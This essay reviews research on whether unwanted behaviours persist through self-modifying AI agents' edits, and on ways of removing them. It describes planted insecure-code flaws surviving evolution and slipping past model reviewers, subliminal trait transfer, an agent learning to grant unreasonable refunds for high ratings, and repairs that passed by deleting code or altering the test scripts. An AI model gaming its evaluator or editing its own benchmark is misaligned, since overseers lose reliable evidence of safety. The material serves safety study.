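Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether a real security flaw would persist as agents modified themselves. They deliberately caused agents in three self-modifying systems to evolve a tendency to write insecure code: the Darwin Gödel Machine (with a modified prompt), HyperAgents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). They then took one affected agent from each system and let it continue to evolve on tasks that neither rewarded nor penalised the flaw.

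After about four to ten further generations, the three agents still produced insecure code in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 test solutions. The flaw also survived in all three when they evolved on a general security benchmark instead. It first spread because it raised the agents' scores, so it was not a hitchhiker then. On the new tasks, which did not reward it, the flaw was close to neutral, and later edits did not remove it.

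This is the most direct evidence against rapid erosion, but the runs were short. The six continuations lasted about 38 generations in total. If each generation had a 5% chance of removing the flaw, there would still be about a 14% chance that all six kept it. The component responsible was also still in use, and the code it led the agents to write usually worked, so it may have been better protected than a routine that never runs.

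Together, the two studies make it plausible that an unselected behaviour could survive a handful of model-written edits, but they do not show that it would survive hundreds. Most GEPA lineages in the study by Li and colleagues contained only one or two accepted rewrites of the relevant file. Tripling the number of proposed edits did not lengthen the lineages much, because the algorithm still tended to choose a version from early in the run. The behaviour could also persist more easily than these studies suggest, since a model may delete a line and later write it again.

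### Does growing code hide the behaviour?

Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic too complex for people to understand or control. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three groups of changes: those to an agent's memory, skills and tools; those to the code that controls it; and those to the model's weights. Changes in each group tend to affect more of the agent's decisions than those in the group before, and to be harder to trace or reverse.

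As code grows more complex, harmful behaviour could plausibly become harder to find, but there is little direct evidence that this has happened in evolved agents. The model-written programs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied grew little, although a large harness could still be hard to inspect.

A flaw can also persist when the code isn't too long for anyone to find it. SICA has a committee of three language-model reviewers examine each proposed change. In Roesner and Kohno's runs with one model, all three approved the insecure instruction as a way to improve the agent's performance. In a run with another model, the agent identified the instruction as a security problem and proposed a safer version, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the original instruction stayed.

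### Has anyone traced such a behaviour through a lineage?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of researchers tracing a naturally arising unwanted behaviour through a lineage of self-edits and showing that it hitchhiked. The closest examples each lack at least one of these elements.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten separate requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour remained fairly stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. They could therefore identify the event that caused the change, but that change was in the agent's memory, not its code. The behaviour itself also appeared to be rewarded, so it was not a hitchhiker.

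In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (2026) planted unsafe code and traced it through successive versions. Their agents evolved programs for directing requests to the right tool and copied functions from one another. The unsafe change let one kind of request skip a confirmation step. The change passed the evaluator that guided evolution, and only a separate audit could detect it.

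The tracing method starts with the earliest unsafe version of the affected agent. It replaces the suspect function with versions from other agents and checks whether the program still behaves the same on a fixed set of inputs, including inputs unrelated to the flaw. When it finds a match, it repeats the search from the matching agent's earliest unsafe version, so it can follow code through several agents even after they have rewritten it.

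In 96.8% of 158 searches, the method identified the correct agent and version or correctly found that there was no outside source. Comparing the text of the programs worked 20.9% of the time, partly because rewritten code no longer resembled its source. The method requires complete archives and a test that reliably triggers the unwanted behaviour. An investigator who did not know about the clean-up routine would not yet have that test.

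The experiment shows that unsafe code can pass an evaluator, move between agents and remain traceable after revision. It cannot show how often this would happen without intervention, because Yu and Cui planted the behaviour and some of their scenarios required rewrites to preserve it. The high success rate is evidence that tracing can work, but not that hidden behaviours usually survive.

### Traits carried in model weights

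Training can also pass on unwanted traits through a model's weights instead of its harness. In what Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning, a model with a trait generated data that appeared unrelated to the trait, and another model acquired the trait by training on that data. The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model.

Shao and colleagues found a related risk in models trained on data that the models had generated themselves. Safety scores fell in every model they tested this way, and the decline was gradual in the two models they tracked over 200 training steps. It could occur even when the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe, so inspecting the training examples for harmful material would not always have revealed the problem.

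These cases resemble hidden hitchhiking because an unwanted trait can pass to a later model without appearing in the material a person would inspect. But the mechanism is different. A harness passes on the clean-up routine when the next version copies its code, and the routine can be copied separately from the search tool. Training adjusts many weights together, and the trait may not correspond to any separate part of the model. The same changes may produce both a useful ability and the unwanted trait, so later editing might not be able to separate them.

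In subliminal learning, a trait can pass from one model to another through training alone, without an evaluator favouring a change that carries it. This transfer depends on the models sharing a base model, whereas an insecure routine in ordinary code can run in a harness whichever model wrote it. These findings show that inspecting content can miss an inherited trait, but not how long a hidden behaviour would survive in self-edited code.

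## What removes hitchhikers, and what does removal cost?

A programmer who knows about the retry loop can delete it. Removing useless or harmful changes that nobody has identified requires a more general method. A search can penalise long programs, separate changes that arrived together, or test for more kinds of harm, but any of these methods can also remove something useful.

### Penalising long programs

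The oldest remedies for bloat restrict a program's size regardless of what its code does. John Koza, who helped establish genetic programming, limited the depth of trees and replaced any child that exceeded the limit with one of its parents. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) describes a side effect of this rule. Large parents produce most of the oversized children, so the rule copies large parents more often than small ones, and the population soon fills with trees close to the limit.

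A linear penalty lowers a program's score in proportion to its length. If *f* is the score, ℓ the length and *c* a coefficient, selection uses

f − c·ℓ

With *c* at 0.1, a 200-node program has to score 10 points more than a 100-node program to do equally well. Choosing *c* is difficult because a value that works early in a run may hinder the search later. Silva also notes that such penalties can leave the search stuck on a local optimum, a program that no small change improves even though much better programs exist.

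*Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) introduced lexicographic parsimony pressure, a method that favors the smaller of two trees only if their scores or ranks are equal, so it never accepts a lower score to get a smaller tree. It reduced tree size in two experiments while scores stayed good, particularly in combination with Koza's depth limit. Ties are common on a problem like Langdon's multiplexer, where whole generations had perfect scores, but rare when a score can take any value. In that case the algorithm can create ties by giving similar scores the same rank.

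De Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Lexi2*, added the same tie-breaker to lexicase selection, which compares programs on one test case at a time in random order. Programs became significantly shorter on all four problems they tried. Scores improved on two and did not get worse on the other two.

The Tarpeian method picks a random fraction of the larger-than-average programs and gives them scores so bad that they leave no descendants. If the fraction is 30%, the large programs that escape must leave 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as many copies as small ones for large programs to keep their share of the population. Silva reports that the method has not outperformed some older and newer alternatives.

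Silva's own method is a depth limit that starts at the depth of the initial trees and rises only when a deeper tree is the best found so far, although that tree can still bring in hitchhikers. The method was among the best in a comparison on four problems, along with Koza's fixed limit and a tournament that selects separately for size and score.

Another of Silva's methods did worse. It capped the total number of nodes in the population, so large programs left room for fewer others. On hard problems, the population tended to collapse to a few programs, often a single small one, before it found a solution. This left too little variation for the search to continue.

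### Deriving the right penalty

The Price equation offers a way to calculate *c* instead of guessing it. Suppose that programs leave copies in proportion to their scores, and that crossover does not change the average length. The average length is then expected to change by

E[Δμ] = Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄

where f̄ is the average score. Subtracting c·ℓ from every score changes the numerator to

Cov(ℓ, f − c·ℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c·Var(ℓ)

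because the covariance of length with itself is its variance. Average length should stay constant when this is zero, which requires

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

This is the slope of the line that best predicts score from length. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) named the method and connected it to the Price equation.

Take four programs with an average length of 50 and an average score of 50:

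| Length | Score | Score minus 0.3 × length |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 33 |
| 40 | 49 | 37 |
| 60 | 51 | 33 |
| 60 | 55 | 37 |

The covariance of length and score is 30 and the variance of length is 100, so *c* is 30/100, or 0.3. Without the penalty, average length would rise by 30/50, or 0.6. The penalty removes the long programs' advantage as a group, but selection still favours the better program of each length.

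A larger coefficient makes programs shrink. At 0.5, the four adjusted scores are 25, 29, 21 and 25, and the average length falls by 0.8 in one generation. The covariance and the variance both change during a run, so the algorithm has to keep recalculating *c*. Silva says the method gives complete control over average size.

The optimisation software HeuristicLab uses a more general formula, c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Cov(ℓ, ℓᵏ), for penalties that grow faster or slower than length. Setting *k* to 1 gives the coefficient above. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a version that shortens programs only when their scores on training data stop predicting their scores on validation data. This version reduced overfitting on two real datasets.

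The derivation does not carry over directly to language models, because their edits can change the average length without any selection. Suppose that every edit adds two lines to each of the four programs. Selection would have to shorten the average by two lines to compensate, which would require a *c* of 0.65. The adjusted scores would be 19, 23, 12 and 16. The best short program would then beat the best long one by 23 to 16, even though its real score is 6 points lower. If the model habitually adds code, controlling size in this way can favor programs with substantially lower real scores.

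### Harm that takes few lines

A size penalty reduces the amount of inert code, but it does little to remove a harmful change that takes up few lines. Suppose the search tool takes 40 lines, the retry loop takes five, and the penalty is 0.05 points per line. The edit's gain falls from 4 points to 1.75, so it still passes the acceptance test. A competing version with the tool but not the loop would score 2.25 points higher, but only 0.25 of that would come from the size penalty. The other 2 points would come from avoiding the harm the loop does.

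A length penalty can even favour harmful edits. If error logging takes 30 lines of code, deleting it gains 1.5 points. The deletion would otherwise be neutral and need a carrier to spread, but the penalty makes selection favour it directly. The same applies to deleting a security check that no test covers.

### Separating the edits

Sexual reproduction separates linked mutations by chance, but a programmer can separate edits deliberately, most simply by submitting each one on its own. This fails when edits depend on each other. It also takes more testing, because detecting a 2-point effect as reliably as a 6-point one takes nine times as many runs.

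Delta debugging works in the opposite direction, starting from the complete set of changes and looking for a smaller set that gives the same result. Andreas Zeller introduced the method in 1999 to find which of many changes had broken a program. It divides the changes into parts and tries each part alone. If one part gives the same result, it discards the rest. If none does, it tries leaving out one part at a time, and if that fails too, it divides the changes more finely.

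Suppose an agent's edit contains five changes:

- A adds the retry loop, which lowers the score by 2 points.
- B adds the search tool.
- C reformats some comments.
- D tells the agent when to use the tool.
- E deletes the error logs.

B and D together raise the score by 6 points but do nothing separately, while C and E never affect it. The full edit gains 4 points, so delta debugging looks for a smaller edit that gains at least 4.

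| What it tries | Gains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AB, CDE | −2, 0 | Neither half is enough |
| A, B, C, DE | −2, 0, 0, 0 | No smaller part is enough |
| BCDE | +6 | A goes |
| BDE | +6 | C goes |
| D, E, BE, BD | 0, 0, 0, +6 | E goes |

The search ends with B and D after 12 tests, because neither works without the other. It has removed one harmful hitchhiker and two neutral ones, and restored the error logs, even though no test could detect that they were missing. Delta debugging keeps a change only if the result depends on it, while an ordinary acceptance test keeps any change that does no measurable harm.

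For five changes, delta debugging is slower than leaving out one change at a time, which gives the same answer in five tests. It is faster when there are many changes and few of them matter. If one change out of 1,024 is responsible for the gain, repeatedly halving the set of changes finds it in at most 20 tests.

The answer is minimal only in that no single remaining change can be left out, so some other combination might be smaller. The method can also discard a useful change if its target is too low. If C were worth 1 point, the complete edit would gain 5. Removing the loop would raise the gain to 7, and the search could then drop C and still exceed the target of 5. Raising the target after each improvement prevents this.

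Noise is a bigger problem for agents. If each of the 12 tests had a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, all 12 would be right only 28% of the time.

Delta debugging is an established tool in automatic program repair. GenProg evolves repairs for bugs in existing software by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program until a version passes every test. That version may also contain edits unrelated to the repair, so GenProg uses delta debugging to discard any edits the tests do not require.

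### Testing for more kinds of harm

Under better tests, a change that previously had no effect on the score lowers it. Held-out tasks, which the search doesn't use, can expose a version that improved only on the benchmark. They lose this value once the search uses them to decide what to keep. Regression tests protect specific abilities by repeating tasks that earlier versions solved. When trials are noisy, though, a strict limit on losses can reject good versions along with bad ones.

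A direct test looks for one particular unwanted behaviour. For the clean-up routine, it can fill the disk and check whether any files disappear. If the routine runs on one ordinary task in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of triggering it. The direct test needs only one task, but someone has to think of the test first. A general test may not help, since the coding flaw that Roesner and Kohno planted in three agents survived further evolution on a security benchmark.

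Each additional test also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless version. With 20 independent tests that each give a false alarm 5% of the time, 64% of harmless versions would fail at least one. Repeating the tests on each candidate reduces false alarms but requires more computation.

### When two parts do the same job

Removal can go wrong even when the tests are accurate. Suppose an agent has two checks, either of which can stop it from deleting files outside the project folder on its own. On ten of the benchmark's 100 tasks, the agent fails if neither check is present.

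| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 90 |
| First check only | 90 |
| Second check only | 90 |
| Neither check | 80 |

A program might have two checks that catch the same errors, so that its score falls by 10 points only if both are removed. An ablation that removes one check at a time would find no effect from either, and a programmer who deletes everything with no measured effect would then delete both. PaperQA2's two ways of gathering evidence may have been redundant in the same way.

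Removing parts in sequence avoids the worst of the problem. Once the first check is gone, removing the second lowers the score, so the second stays. Delta debugging would also leave one check. The agent no longer has a backup, however, and which check survives depends on the order of the tests.

The backup check may matter more in use than on the benchmark. Suppose each check independently misses 10% of dangerous deletions, so that together they miss 1%. On the benchmark's ten relevant tasks, the second check prevents an average of 0.9 failures, which noise could easily hide. In use, it would prevent 90% of the accidents that the first check lets through.

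Testing parts in pairs would reveal this kind of overlap, but a harness with 27 modules has 351 pairs, and one with 48 has 1,128. Three parts that all do the same job would still look useless, because removing any two leaves the third to do it.

### Repairs that deleted the problem

Delta debugging an edit and delta debugging a whole program have opposite effects on untested code. In the five-change example, the method started from the old agent, so it undid an unnecessary deletion and restored the logs. If it started from an empty file, it would keep only the lines needed to pass the tests and would delete the logs, the backup check and every feature that the benchmark doesn't test.

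Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that a program can lose a lot of useful behaviour without failing a test. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Qi and colleagues reran the 414 published repairs and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 repairs gave correct outputs on the tests meant to validate them, and 104 of those were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. GenProg had correctly repaired only two of the 105 bugs.

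Many bad repairs had passed because the tests didn't check the program's output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported an error when it finished. Bad repairs to the programming language PHP could also make the test scripts report success, because the scripts were written in PHP and ran on the repaired version. An agent that can edit the code that runs its benchmark could make a bad change pass in the same way.

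The deletions also broke behavior that the tests didn't check. For example, libtiff had a faulty check for numbers that were too large. One test triggered the check wrongly, and no test relied on it to work, so the repairs removed it. Removing it restored a security hole that had let remote attackers run their own code. Other repairs removed ordinary features or stopped programs from releasing memory they no longer needed.

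Selection favoured these deletions because they made a failing test pass, so they were not hitchhikers. The lost features were a side effect. Delta debugging could not have restored them, since the repair depended on the deletion. A clean-up that removes all code that isn't needed to pass the tests could also delete untested features, and it could remove much more, because each deletion would only have to leave the score unchanged.

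Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to test how well deletion works by itself. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It found repairs that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct repairs for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg, so deletion is occasionally the right repair. Kali's incorrect repairs also often pointed to the faulty lines.

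The researchers then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad repairs, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new repairs for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none.

Stronger tests eliminated the harmful changes but did not lead the search to better ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have made the right edit. Another repair system could reach correct repairs for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could reach only three of those. A language model can write code the program doesn't already contain, so stronger tests might help it more, though the original tests would mislead it just as easily.

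### Is inert code worth keeping?

Peter Angeline argued in 1994 that researchers should not suppress inert code, because it might be essential to evolving good programs. Besides protecting working code from crossover, inert code may supply material for later improvements. A branch that does nothing in one program can become active when crossover moves it to another. It can also change without lowering the program's score, and a later version may turn out to be useful.

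Some experiments support him. Silva cites evidence that working code becomes shorter when introns are present and crossover is destructive, as it did in Nordin and Banzhaf's runs. The shorter code may generalise better. When researchers deliberately inserted inert code, it generally helped programs written as sequences of instructions but usually made tree-based programs worse. According to Silva, deleting redundant code during a run can make the population settle too early on a poor solution.

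The Royal Road experiments showed that hill climbers can benefit from accepting neutral changes, but they used strings of fixed length, so they do not show that a program benefits from carrying thousands of unused lines.

Other results suggest that programs can do without most of their inert code. Streeter reports that simple changes to selection eliminated bloat without hurting performance, and that eliminating it helped more on harder problems. De Lima and colleagues also found no loss of fitness when selection favoured the shorter of equally good programs. Inert code takes memory and time to copy and may take time to run, so it is worth keeping only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

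The conflict may come partly from how much code each method removes. A preference for shorter programs leaves some inert code in place, while an editor that deletes every redundant branch it finds may remove much of the population's variety. A search can avoid that risk by pruning only at the end, as Koza did when he simplified the best program from each run. An agent's developers could likewise prune the version they intend to use and keep the unpruned ones in the archive, but the search would still use extra resources running bloated versions.

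### A library that grew and then shrank

Some self-modifying systems prune while they are still evolving. *RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges which of several edited images best follows an instruction. The judging model has fixed weights. A second model maintains a library of "skills" (written guidelines for scoring) and "tools" (procedures for particular checks, such as reading the text in an image).

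The system learned from 100 examples of human preferences. It used about 70 to diagnose mistakes and propose changes to the library, and the other 30 or so to test the proposals. It accepted a proposal only if validation accuracy rose, and it accepted 41.4% of the proposals for tools but only 8.1% of those for skills.

| Stage | Skills | Tools | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty library | 0 | 0 | 42.5% |
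| Iteration 10 | 6 | 3 | 52.5% |
| Iteration 49 | 8 | 5 | 52.5% |
| Iteration 69 | 3 | 4 | 62.5% |

The library grew by four entries between iterations 10 and 49, but accuracy did not improve. Pruning began around iteration 50, and the final library had seven entries instead of 13 and scored 10 points higher. If the removed entries caused the difference, some of them were harmful.

The growth is hard to reconcile with the acceptance test, which should have rejected any update that did not raise accuracy. The 13 entries may have belonged to a candidate that the system never formally accepted. If so, the accepted library shrank by less than the table suggests, and the extra entries had not passed the test.

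The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. With about 30 examples, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 9 points. The system chose its final library by repeatedly testing candidates on those same examples, which favours candidates that score well by chance. The pruning also replaced the library with a leaner configuration in one large revision, so the improvement could have come from changes to the entries that remained.

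Performance on separate benchmarks is better evidence that the final library is useful. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, average accuracy was 47.4% with the library and 38.1% without it. But this comparison does not include the 13-entry version, so it does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from pruning. Restoring the deleted entries one at a time and in groups, then testing each version on new examples, would show whether any had been harmful.
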